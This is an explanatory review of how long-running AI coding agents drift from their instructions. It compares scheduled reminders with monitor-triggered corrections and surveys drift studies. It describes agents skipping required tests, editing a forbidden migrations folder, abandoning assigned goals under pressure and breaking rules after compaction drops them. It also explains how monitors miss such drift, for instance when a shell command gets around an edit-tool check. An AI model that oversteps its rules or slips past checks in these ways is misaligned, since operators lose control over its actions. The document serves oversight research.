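# Scheduled versus state-triggered interventions for keeping long-running AI agents on specification

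## What does it mean to keep an agent on specification, and when can a correction be made?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task or something stops it. Developers and users give the agent instructions about what to do and what to leave alone, and over a long run it can stop following some of them. Its operators can correct it at fixed intervals, whatever it is doing, or only when a check finds that it has strayed. The choice affects how long a mistake lasts and how often an operator interrupts an agent that was following its instructions.

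### The loop and the software around it

A language model alone only turns text into more text. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), it becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, gives it at least a memory, to carry information from one call to the next, and tools, to act on its surroundings. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four components, all active while the task is still running: a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the model's input, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. Corrections come from the control mechanisms.

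*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent runs. The harness assembles a prompt, which holds standing instructions (usually called the system prompt), a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One pass through this cycle is a step, and the full record of an agent's steps in one run is its trajectory.

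Codex resends the whole conversation unchanged at every step, adding new material at the end. The instructions therefore stay at the top while file contents and command outputs accumulate below them. The conversation must fit within the context window, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. When the conversation approaches this limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with something shorter.

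In a short chat, the user reads every reply and can correct a mistake in the next message. During a run of several hundred steps, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls between two messages from the user, and often nobody reads them as they happen. The instructions also become a small part of what the model reads. If they take up 3,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500, they make up about one per cent of the text after 200 steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* notes that models recall less accurately from a fuller context. It also warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes apparent later. A rule about a folder that the agent has not yet reached could be lost this way. Some harnesses guard against this. Mistral's coding agent, for example, puts the user's earlier messages back in beside the summary, according to Barbaste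 and colleagues.

An agent is also more likely to break a rule in a longer run. If it breaks one at random in one step out of a thousand, it has a 99% chance of completing 10 steps without a violation, but only about an 82% chance of completing 200. Because the agent acts on real files, later steps build on earlier mistakes.

### A 200-step task

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to replace an outdated date-handling library throughout the code of an online shop, a job of about 200 steps. The user also tells the agent to run the tests after every edit and never to touch the `migrations/` folder, whose scripts record changes the shop has already made to its live database. The task and these two rules form the agent's specification, meaning what its developer, operator or user has told it to do and not to do.

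An agent instructed to run the tests after every edit does so for its first 60 steps. At step 64 it changes two lines and moves to another file without testing. It tests after editing that file at step 67, but later skips tests again, and by step 150 it is testing after one edit in six. No single step looks alarming, and each skipped test has some local excuse, such as a tiny change or an obviously related next file. The example is based on *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), which describes an agent that follows this rule for a few turns but has stopped 20 tool calls later, although the instruction is still in its system prompt.

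The agent breaks the folder rule in a different way. It follows the rule through step 139, but at step 140 a test breaks, and the agent traces the fault to a script in `migrations/` and edits the script.

Both are drift, a departure from the specification that arises or grows during a run even though the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) don't change.

An operator could avoid some of this by enforcing the rules in code instead of relying on the model to follow them. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that Claude treats their instruction files as context and not as enforced configuration. The harness, by contrast, can refuse any write to `migrations/`, and it can run the tests itself, as the harness of the coding agent Aider does after applying the model's edits. Where such enforcement is easy and complete, there is little reason to use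 reminders. But many instructions, such as "keep the changes small" or "don't alter what customers see", can't be reduced to a line of code. The two rules here are unusually easy to check, so they are good for illustration but make every method of checking look somewhat better than it would with most rules.

### Observing, correcting, and what the correction contains

Operators decide when to observe the agent, when to correct it, and what the correction should contain. Discussions of the subject often conflate these three decisions.

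Observing an agent requires a monitor, which may be a fixed rule, a classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text). How often the monitor runs can vary widely. Anthropic sorts the hooks in Claude Code (points where the harness runs an operator's script) into those that fire once per session, once per turn, and on every tool call. A turn lasts from the user's message to the agent's final reply. On the shop task, a check at the end of each turn runs only once, after all 200 steps, when the script in `migrations/` has been wrong for 60 of them.

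An intervention is anything done during the run to bring the agent back to its specification. A scheduled intervention happens at a time fixed in advance, while a state-triggered one happens only when the monitor's reading meets a set condition. There are three common ways to combine the timing of observation with the timing of correction.

| When the agent is observed | When it is corrected | On the 200-step task |
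|---|---|---|
| Never | By the clock | The harness repeats both rules after steps 25, 50, 75 and so on, even if the agent has broken neither |
| At intervals | Only if the check finds drift | After steps 25, 50, 75 and so on, a second model reads the latest 25 steps and writes to the agent only if it finds a broken rule |
| At every step | Only if the check finds drift | A rule examines every tool call, and the harness intervenes as soon as the call meets the condition |

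The "clock" usually counts something other than minutes, such as steps, tokens or batches of tool calls. For example, Anthropic suggests using a hook in its software kit for building agents to insert a project's conventions after each batch of tool calls, before the next call to the model, with no monitor involved. OpenDev, Bui's open-source coding agent, instead responds to the agent's state. After each pass through its loop, eight detectors check the conversation for things like five file reads in a row or an attempt to finish with items still open on the to-do list. A detector that fires adds a short reminder to the prompt.

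Many systems check an agent on a schedule but correct it only if its behaviour calls for it. In a harness that Anthropic built for long coding runs, one agent wrote an application in a series of sprints, each covering one feature, and a second agent graded every sprint. If any grade fell below a threshold, the first agent received detailed feedback on what had gone wrong. A later version moved the grading to a single pass at the end of the run, but whether the first agent had to act still depended on the grade. Barbaste and colleagues report that Google's Gemini CLI has a similar check for agents stuck in a loop. After 30 turns on one prompt, a language model examines the run at intervals that the harness adjusts. Calling such systems "scheduled" or "triggered" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether the term refers to the timing of the checks or of the corrections. Control theory studies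 this choice under the name "event-triggered control".

The third choice, content, is partly limited by what the harness has observed. A harness that has not checked the agent's actions can repeat the rules, but it cannot write "you edited `cart.py` at step 64 and did not run the tests". Comparing scheduled reminders with triggered advice therefore changes both the timing and the message, and either could cause a difference in the outcome. A fair test of timing would send the same words under both policies.

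### Forms of intervention

The forms below differ in how much information the harness needs before it can use them and in how much freedom they leave the agent.

- A generic reminder tells the agent to keep following its instructions, without repeating them or mentioning anything it has done.
- A full restatement puts the whole specification back at the end of the prompt, which costs tokens each time and includes rules that the agent is already obeying.
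- Specific advice names the lapse and the next move: "three edits since the last test run; run the tests now".
- Blocking stops an action before it takes effect, while undoing restores the files to an earlier saved state.
- A fresh context clears the conversation and starts the agent again from a written handoff.
- A handover pauses the run and asks a person what to do.

The first three are only text, which a model can ignore. They usually arrive as a new message at the end of the prompt. According to Bolin, adding messages instead of rewriting old ones means the provider can reuse earlier computation, because the start of the prompt stays identical.

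Blocking prevents the action itself. In a worked example from Anthropic, a script inspects a shell command before it runs, finds `rm -rf`, which deletes files without asking, and returns a refusal. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. On the shop task, the same mechanism could stop the edit at step 140. It is less useful for the testing rule, because a skipped test leaves no action to block. The nearest equivalent is to keep the agent from finishing. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, has a guard that makes the agent continue instead of ending with its final answer if it has changed code files without fresh evidence that they work.

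Undoing an agent's work is complicated because the work leaves traces in both the files and the conversation. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, saves snapshots at each step and can return both to an earlier point. Pi, another open-source coding agent, can return to an earlier branch of the conversation but leaves the files as they are. If the harness restores only the files, the conversation still records the edit to the script, and the model may act as if that edit were still in place.

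A fresh context starts a new agent, whereas compaction keeps the same agent running with a shortened history. Anthropic describes the restart as a clean slate that requires a handoff document containing everything the next agent needs. If that document omits the folder rule, the correction itself removes part of the specification.

A correction can hand the decision to the user. Bui's harness first warns an agent that keeps making an identical tool call, and if the call recurs, it halts the run and asks the user whether to allow the repetition or stop it. A correction can also change the model's activations directly as it computes.

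### False alarms, missed drift and delay

A monitor can raise a false alarm, miss drift, or detect drift too late. A false alarm is a trigger when the agent has not drifted. For example, a rule that fires whenever an edit isn't followed by the command `pytest` will fire if the agent runs the same tests through the project's own shortcut, `make check`, even though the agent has done what the user asked. A monitor can miss drift when it checks only some of the ways an agent can act. If a rule guards `migrations/` by checking every call to the editing tool, an agent can still change the script with a shell command, and the drift goes undetected until someone compares the folder with its original state.

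Whether an alarm is false can depend on how you read the specification. Does opening a file in `migrations/` without changing it count as touching the folder? Must the agent run the tests after correcting a spelling mistake in a comment? The user probably never thought about either question, and two careful people labelling the same trajectory could disagree.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of drift and the trigger. The forbidden edit comes at step 140, so a competent judge that reads the trajectory every 25 steps finds it at step 150, a delay of 10 steps. With that interval, the delay ranges from 0 to 24 steps and averages 12 if drift is equally likely to begin at any step. Checking each call before it executes has no delay, so the harness can still prevent the damage.

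For slow drift, the delay depends heavily on the trigger condition. A rule that fires as soon as an edit has no test after it would fire at every edit, before the agent could run a test, so every alarm in the first 60 steps would be false. A rule that waits for a second edit with no test in between fires at step 67, three steps after the first lapse. But it would also fire when the agent renames a function in one file and then updates the code that uses it in another. Few users would want a test between those two edits, because it would be bound to fail. The operator might therefore wait for three untested edits in a row. If the agent first makes three in a row at step 97, the delay grows from 3 steps to 33.

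A purely scheduled reminder has no monitor, so it cannot raise a false alarm in this sense, though many of its messages may reach an agent that is doing nothing wrong. Triggered systems can also end up sending messages on a nearly fixed schedule. Operators often add a cooldown, a minimum number of steps between two interventions, or cap the number of reminders, as Bui does after finding that a reminder repeated at every pass becomes noise. If the monitor's condition holds almost all the time, because the agent has drifted permanently or the threshold is too tight, a cooldown of 25 steps produces a message every 25 steps.

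## How is drift over a long run measured, and what has been found?

How often an agent needs correcting depends on how quickly it drifts. Published findings range from agents hardly ever drifting to drifting within a dozen steps, but much of that variation arises because researchers use "drift" to mean different things and so measure different things.

### Four kinds of measure

The simplest measure counts how many rules in the written specification an agent breaks at each step. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve requests in a row and checked the resulting code with a text pattern. One rule required `anonymize=False` whenever the code exported user records, so the pattern only had to match `True` or `False`. The researchers found this more reliable than a language-model judge. But few rules can be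 checked this easily, and pattern matching can't distinguish an agent that ignores a rule from one that tries to follow it and fails.

A count of completed violations also leaves out the preparation for them. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an agent under sustained pressure that wrote at least one query without a required restriction in all 15 runs, but contacted people outside the permitted group in only two. The failure rate is 100% if the evaluator counts runs with such a query and 13% if it counts runs with such a contact. The rate also depends on how often the agent has an opportunity to break the rule. On the shop task, an agent that never needs to open `migrations/` will have a perfect record there, which is little evidence that it would obey the rule if it did need to.

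Another way to measure drift is to make the agent choose between its assigned goal and a competing one. The experimenter builds a setting in which every action serves one goal or the other, then calculates the share of actions that served the competing goal. This gives a clear score at each step without a judge, but it misses other kinds of drift, such as pursuing the assigned goal by forbidden means.

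Judges can handle instructions that pattern matching can't check. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label sampled steps as aligned, deviating or unclear. Another reviewer relabelled a fifth of the sample and agreed with the model on 92.3% of the goal labels, but almost every label was "aligned", so even careless reviewers would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.443.

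The last kind compares the distribution of an agent's outputs at two times or under two conditions. A common distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $Q$ is the reference distribution and $P$ the current one. Suppose the shop agent at first runs the tests after every edit, so that edits and test runs each make up half of those two actions. By step 150 it tests after one edit in six, and the shares are 6/7 and 1/7. The divergence is then about 0.28, against 0 for no change. The trouble is that legitimate progress also changes the distribution. An agent that finishes reading the code and starts editing it will show a large divergence, while one forbidden edit among hundreds of permitted ones barely registers.

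The reference distribution can come from several places. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes using the agent's own first 20 interactions, so an agent that starts badly and improves will appear to drift. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) samples 24 possible next actions from the same agent with its full history and again with a summary, to isolate the summary's effect. Researchers can also use another model as the reference, and divergence measured that way can level off instead of growing. All of these methods detect change but don't determine whether it is bad. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes distinguishing acceptable adaptation from drift as an open problem with no standard criterion.

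### The trading experiment

Later work on goal drift builds on an experiment in *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). A language model manages a portfolio for a fictional fund. Its system prompt gives it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Each step is a trading quarter, in which the model reads news and forecasts, looks up emissions with a tool, and buys or sells. The companies with fast-growing stocks have high emissions, so no purchase serves both goals.

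The pressure to drift comes from the agent's surroundings. News articles describe rivals prospering under the opposite policy, a pension fund writes that the strategy is hurting its retirees, and colleagues ask distracting technical questions. Once the agent starts to drift, news articles praise its new direction. No message tells the agent to change its goal. In a harder version, the system prompt instructs the agent to pursue profit until the fund reaches $5 billion and then switch to cutting emissions, which includes selling the heavy emitters. The profit phase lasts 2 to 64 steps, and the agent has to notice for itself when the fund reaches the threshold.

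For the main score, let $\phi$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks matching its assigned goal. Drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}}-\phi_{\text{test}}),$$

where the baseline is the same model in a run without pressure. If it invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. After a goal switch, Arike and colleagues also scored drift through inaction, which is the extra share of the final portfolio still sitting in stocks that the agent should have sold. They averaged over 20 random seeds.

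All four models drifted with a plain system prompt. When the assigned goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended with scores above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended between 0.5 and 0.6. When the goal was emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding two sentences to the prompt, which told the model that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. The plain-prompt scores therefore partly reflect vague instructions. They also mix two effects, because every baseline run used the stronger prompt.

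The goal switch separated the models more clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a 64-step profit phase of about 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought correctly but increasingly failed to sell its old holdings. Across models, inaction scores were higher than action scores. This is a problem for a monitor that examines tool calls, because the fault is a call the agent never makes.

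### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They replaced the cumulative score with one based on the current portfolio. The new score is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones, so an agent that recovers can return to 0. With profit as the assigned goal, every newer model stayed at or close to 0 over 30 steps under pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, drifted.

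The experimenters then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. In a separate test, each model worked towards profit for 15 steps. The experimenters then rewrote the system prompt to make emissions the goal instead of profit, leaving the model's earlier actions visible to it.

| Model | Its own 30 steps under pressure | Taking over the drifted run | Goal reversed after its own history |
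|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Held the goal | Recovered | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Held the goal | Recognised the goal but recovered incompletely | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Held the goal | Recognised the goal but recovered incompletely | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Held the goal | Did not recover consistently | Kept the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Held the goal | Continued the drift | Switched |
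| Qwen3-235B | Held the goal | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

When the inherited run also contained a goal switch after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell what GPT-4o mini had bought.

The takeovers in the table all continued a single drifted run, so the ranking of models may not be stable. The results also depended on the setting. In a hospital version, the agent had to rank insured patients first despite messages in favor of ranking by medical urgency, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after taking over a run under pressure. The takeover results are still relevant to any harness that passes work between models or sub-agents, because an agent that holds its goal well from a clean start may not correct a drifted history from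 another agent.

### What 2026 agents do over several hours

Bai and colleagues tested much more recent models on much longer runs. Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 built browser games from long written specifications. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the agent, and the harness compacted the context several times during the run. The researchers divided each run into quarters and had the reviewer judge up to eight operations from each. Between 96% and 100% of the judged operations served the task, and the share did not fall towards the end. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3 did worst in the first quarter, at 84.5%, and reached 96.2% in the last.

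They also checked whether each operation followed the plan that the agent had written at the start. On the large tasks, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that did so fell from 100% to 91.4% by the last quarter of the run. Nearly all of the off-plan work still served the goal, so the agent had drifted from its early plan but not from the current task. The two typically differed because the task's scope had grown, with approval, since the agent wrote the plan.

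This harness was already correcting its agents, so the finding doesn't show that such agents can do without correction. The harness gave each planned task to a fresh sub-agent, reviewed the result against the specification, and kept a written ledger of progress. The sample could also easily have missed rare breaches. It covered about 8% of operations, so a single forbidden edit had only about an 8% chance of being included.

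Tests for breaches of particular rules do find them. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, the first missed permission came at a median of 42% of the way through the run, and 35% of these first breaches fell in the first third. This is roughly the pattern expected if a breach were equally likely at any point. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 open models in a harness that kept prompting them until they finished. Almost all the violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool result, and in most of the judged runs the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

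*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 real coding sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. The researchers copied the conversation at chosen points, asked the copy a question and then discarded it, so that the measurement didn't disturb the run. A judge rated how closely the answer kept to an AI assistant's usual manner, and the researchers compared this rating with the same model's rating after an equal length of filler text. The shift was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Among models from September 2026, Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and GPT-6 hardly at all. But five judges could not agree on whether the average shift across sessions was positive or negative. A change in manner also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has stopped following instructions. An agent that starts naming a favourite programming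 language may still obey an instruction to leave `migrations/` alone.

As of late 2026, leading agents rarely lose track of what they are building over several hours, at least with a supportive harness, but they still break individual rules both early and late in a run. There is much less evidence on runs of several days.

Rath gives figures for far longer periods, including a 42% fall in task success and detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents. Rath set the correct answers through the simulation's own parameters and labelled the results "projected", but the discussion uses phrases such as "our data shows" and "our longest observation windows", which make the figures easy to misquote as field data. The 42% compares workflows that Rath's index had already classed as drifted with those it had classed as stable,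 so it isn't the average effect of running for longer. The decline speeds up over time in the simulation, but this isn't evidence that real agents behave the same way.

### What causes drift?

One proposed cause of drift is that instructions lose influence as the context grows. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer but continue to follow requirements. The proposed explanation is that a rule stated at turn 2 competes for the model's attention with everything that follows. Arike and colleagues found little evidence that distance alone causes drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same total length, drift was much lower in almost every case. That test isn't decisive, though, because a repeated token gives the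 model very little to attend to.

An agent may also imitate its own earlier actions. This could explain why requirements last better than prohibitions, since each test run leaves an example in the context for the agent to copy, while avoiding a folder does not. Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's past messages with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such examples. Most of the correlations with each model's original drift were not statistically significant, so they called the evidence suggestive. The takeover and goal-reversal experiments by Menon and colleagues are better evidence. A takeover also leaves the agent with a portfolio to unwind, but when Arike and colleagues cleared the conversation and kept the portfolio, in a test without pressure, drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase. This suggests that the earlier conversation causes most of the drift.

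Competing goals in the environment clearly affect drift. In one test by Saebo and colleagues, the system prompt told the agent to save time by reusing a cached login check, while comments in the code gave reasons to use the slower, safer check. By the ninth of twelve requests, GPT-5 mini was breaking its instruction in all ten runs. It barely drifted when the instruction was to put security first and the comments promoted speed. Training had apparently given it a preference for security, which the comments in the first case reinforced. The pressure to finish a task, as in *Unfinished-Bench*, may have a similar effect. Other agents can also make rule-breaking more or less frequent. In the simulated societies of *Emergence World* (2026), agents running Grok broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when grouped only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4% in a mixed group. For agents running Claude,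 the rate rose from zero to 0.04%.

The best-tested cause of drift is the loss of instructions in compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall, 38% when the summary dropped the rule and 0% when the summary kept it. Putting the rule back into a summary that lacked it brought violations back to zero in the one model Chen tested this way. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern, with violation rates of 0% when the summary kept the constraints and 87% when it omitted them.

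Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which exaggerates the problem. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real user sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Both rules on the shop task are of the kind dropped more often. A harness that keeps them in a preserved system message avoids this loss, and Chen measured no increase in violations with that setup.

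Agents sometimes remember a rule but lose track of whether it applies. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a task in which agents must not move locked files, and which files are locked keeps changing. Agents that acted without reasoning first broke the rule increasingly often as the episode went on, while the violation rate stayed low for agents that reasoned before acting. Repeating the rule would do little to help an agent that has lost track of which files are locked.

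### Three shapes of drift

The best time to correct an agent depends on how its drift progresses. In a steady decline, adherence falls by about the same amount each step, as it roughly does for the agents that lose track of locks. If the share of skipped tests grows by one percentage point per step and the operator will tolerate 20 points, correcting the agent every 20 steps is enough, and a monitor adds little.

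Random wandering has no such trend. If adherence moves up or down by one point at random each step, it takes an average of 400 steps to get 20 points from where it started, with a standard deviation of more than 300 steps. Any fixed interval will interrupt many runs that are fine and reach others too late, so a monitor that checks the current state is more useful here. There is little evidence of this pattern in real agents. One possible example is the hospital runs by Menon and colleagues, in which scores fluctuated more than in the trading simulation.

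A sudden break gives no warning. The shop agent obeys the folder rule for 139 steps and edits the script at step 140, so a monitor that tracks a gradual trend would have detected nothing beforehand. A check on each action before it takes effect can stop such a break, while a reminder can at most make it less likely. Where breaks occur may still be predictable. In *BABA-Bench*, 68% of the model-scenario combinations that had a missed permission had one in at least two runs, so an operator who has tested a task may know which decisions to guard. The timing of compaction is predictable because the harness performs it, and the harness can restore the rules immediately afterwards without a clock or a monitor.

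Published averages can hide whether agents drift gradually or switch abruptly. Saebo and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini's violation rate, averaged across ten runs, climbs to 100% over nine requests. Such a curve could come from ten agents that each became gradually less reliable, or from ten that each obeyed perfectly up to some request and never again. Only the results of individual runs can show which happened. Gradual drift would call for a reminder every few requests, while an abrupt switch would call for a check on every request.

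## What do corrections on a fixed schedule achieve?

A scheduled reminder is the easiest correction to build because the harness needs only a counter and some text to insert. In most published tests, reminders improve compliance, but the gain varies a lot between models and depends on how the model has behaved so far. Few of these tests involved agents using tools, and hardly any ran for hundreds of steps.

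### How a reminder reaches the model

Vectara's *Reminders*, documentation for a commercial agent-building platform, describes a typical mechanism. The operator writes a short text, and the platform adds it to the end of a user's message or a tool's result before the model reads it. In a long unattended run, no new user messages arrive, so the reminder has to go in the tool results. On the shop task, the model might read the contents of `cart.py` and, directly below them, "Reminder: run the tests after every edit".

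A reminder's position affects how much authority it has. A reminder at the end of the user's message looks to the model like something the user wrote. One at the end of a tool result sits beside file contents and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions that the model should not obey. Anthropic's chat apps add reminders to the end of the user's message, but a user can type something that looks the same. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's *System Prompts* therefore advises caution about tagged text in the user's message that encourages Claude to act against its values. A model that has learned to be cautious about such text may also give less weight to a real reminder.

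The harness can keep the reminder in the conversation or discard it after one use. Vectara leaves its stored record of the session unchanged and adds the reminder only to what the model reads. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's current plan to the prompt at every step without storing it, so old versions don't pile up. Copies that stay in the conversation can also go out of date. If the user of the shop agent later allows edits to one file in `migrations/`, every earlier copy of the rule still forbids them.

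### Why the end of the prompt may matter more

Current models can keep to a task for hours, so Vectara's claim that an instruction from turn 1 is effectively invisible to the model by turn 40 is too strong for them. But position could plausibly still matter, because a language model divides its attention among all the earlier text. When it produces a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to one. If every token scored equally, the weight on the shop agent's instructions would match their share of the text, which shrinks to about 1% by the end of the run. Trained models can give a relevant instruction far more than its equal share, but the instruction still competes with a growing amount of text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this explanation in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*,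 after finding drift within eight rounds of conversation in chatbots of that period.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a more direct test, which increased the model's attention to the instruction without adding text. Qwen2.5-1.5B was instructed to answer only in French while the user wrote in English for eight turns. Without a boost to attention, it stayed in French throughout 78% of the conversations, compared with 84% with a weak boost and 91% with a stronger one. A boost that grew with the length of the text did no better than a constant one, so the extra attention itself seems to have helped. This is a very small model, though, and larger ones may already give the instruction enough attention.

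A second copy of an instruction can also help when the first is still in the model's context. In one test in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026), an instruction in the system prompt succeeded in 842 of 1,000 cases, and adding a second copy at the end of the prompt raised this to 971. The first copy generally had most of the effect. With extra copies, the model's working followed the requested procedure more closely, but its final answers were no more accurate overall.

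### Choosing when to remind

By default, Vectara's platform inserts a reminder at every matching event. Operators can instead set it to skip the first few events and then insert one at every *n*th. For crucial rules in long sessions, Vectara suggests skipping 4 to 8 events and then reminding every 3 to 5 events, since it considers early reminders a waste of tokens while the system prompt is still close. It advises reminding more often if the model still drifts and less often if the reminders seem unnecessary. The documentation includes no measurements to support these numbers, and the best interval depends on how much worse a lapse is than an extra reminder.

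Suppose the operator of the shop agent skips 6 tool results and then reminds after every fourth, with one tool call per step. The agent gets reminders at steps 7, 11, 15 and so on, 49 in all. If the harness compacts the conversation after step 100, both counters restart. The last reminder before compaction comes at step 99 and the next at step 107, twice the usual gap. Vectara resets the counters deliberately, because it treats compaction as a sign that the earlier history has stopped guiding the model and that the reminder schedule should start again. But the restart also brings back the initial delay, and a summary can drop a rule, as Chen found. If the rule appears only in the conversation and not in the system prompt, the agent may have lost it and will get no reminder until step 107.

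A harness can avoid this by restoring the rules during compaction. Fan and colleagues' harness keeps the system prompt, the original task description and at least the last two steps word for word, and summarises only the steps in between. This protects both rules in the shop task, but it wouldn't protect a rule that the user added at step 80, because the harness would eventually summarise that step.

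A planned restart is a stronger scheduled correction than a reminder. The harness might start a fresh agent after every 50 steps or every completed feature, with the specification at the top of a nearly empty prompt. A restart also removes the record of earlier lapses, which a reminder leaves in place for the agent to imitate. Bai and colleagues tested a harness that used such restarts, but they did not compare it with a version without them.

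Anthropic's chat apps use at least one reminder tied to conversation length, apparently alongside others tied to content. The 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, in Anthropic's *System prompts*, state that Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations and that a set of reminders may appear in special tags. The September 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists `long_conversation_reminder` beside five others, including `cyber_warning` and `ip_reminder`, and states that Anthropic may send reminders when a classifier fires or another condition is met.

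The prompt doesn't specify the reminder's wording, the length at which it first appears, or whether it then repeats. Anthropic says that the published prompts don't apply to its developer interface and that some chats use unpublished versions. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) notes that the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where long autonomous runs are more common, are also unpublished. These documents show that Anthropic considers such a reminder worth having, but they contain no evidence of how well it works.

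### The equilibrium model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, proposed a mathematical model of drift and tested scheduled reminders against it. At turn $t$, a test model produces a probability distribution $q_t$ over possible next tokens, and a reference model produces $p_t$ from the same conversation. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

$$D_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t).$$

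The reference was GPT-4.1, with the user's original goal in its prompt. A high $D_t$ therefore means only that the test model writes differently from GPT-4.1. The divergence changes from turn to turn according to

$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g_t(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, $\eta_t$ is random noise no larger than $\epsilon$, and $\delta_t\ge 0$ is the reduction from a reminder. An equilibrium $D^*$ is a level at which the expected change is zero.

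For example, suppose $g(D)=2-0.2D$ and there is no noise. Without reminders, divergence settles at 10, since it rises when it is below that level and falls when it is above. One reminder of strength 5 lowers it from 10 to 5, but over the next three turns it climbs back to 6, 6.8 and 7.4. A reminder of strength 1 on every turn has a lasting effect, lowering the equilibrium from 10 to 5. On this account, drift doesn't grow without limit, and an occasional reminder wears off unless something sustains its effect.

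The first experiment was an eight-turn rewriting task. The model had to produce exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within a word limit, while later messages asked for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. Reminders came at turns 3 and 6. In an example from the paper, with a 130-word limit and a reminder at turn 4, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 170 and then 160 words before the reminder and 125 after it. The task is ambiguous, though, because a model that adds the anecdote is doing what the latest message asked.

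The second experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The test models played the customers rather than the agents with the tools. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 restated the customer's goal. Another language model, o1, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted that goal and the customer's profile.

| Model playing the customer | Average divergence, without → with reminders | Average rating, without → with reminders |
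|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 (down 7%) | 2.8 → 3.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 (down 6%) | 2.9 → 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 (down 12%) | 2.7 → 3.4 |

Divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band without reminders and did not grow. It usually dropped immediately after a reminder, though it sometimes rose again later. The higher ratings are better evidence that the reminders helped than the drop in divergence, because agreement with GPT-4.1 is only a proxy for following the goal. Dongre and colleagues also mention reductions of up to 30% and a perfect rating of 5.0. These figures match a different table in the paper, whose divergences are more than ten times smaller than those above and hard to reconcile with them.

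### Does the model hold up?

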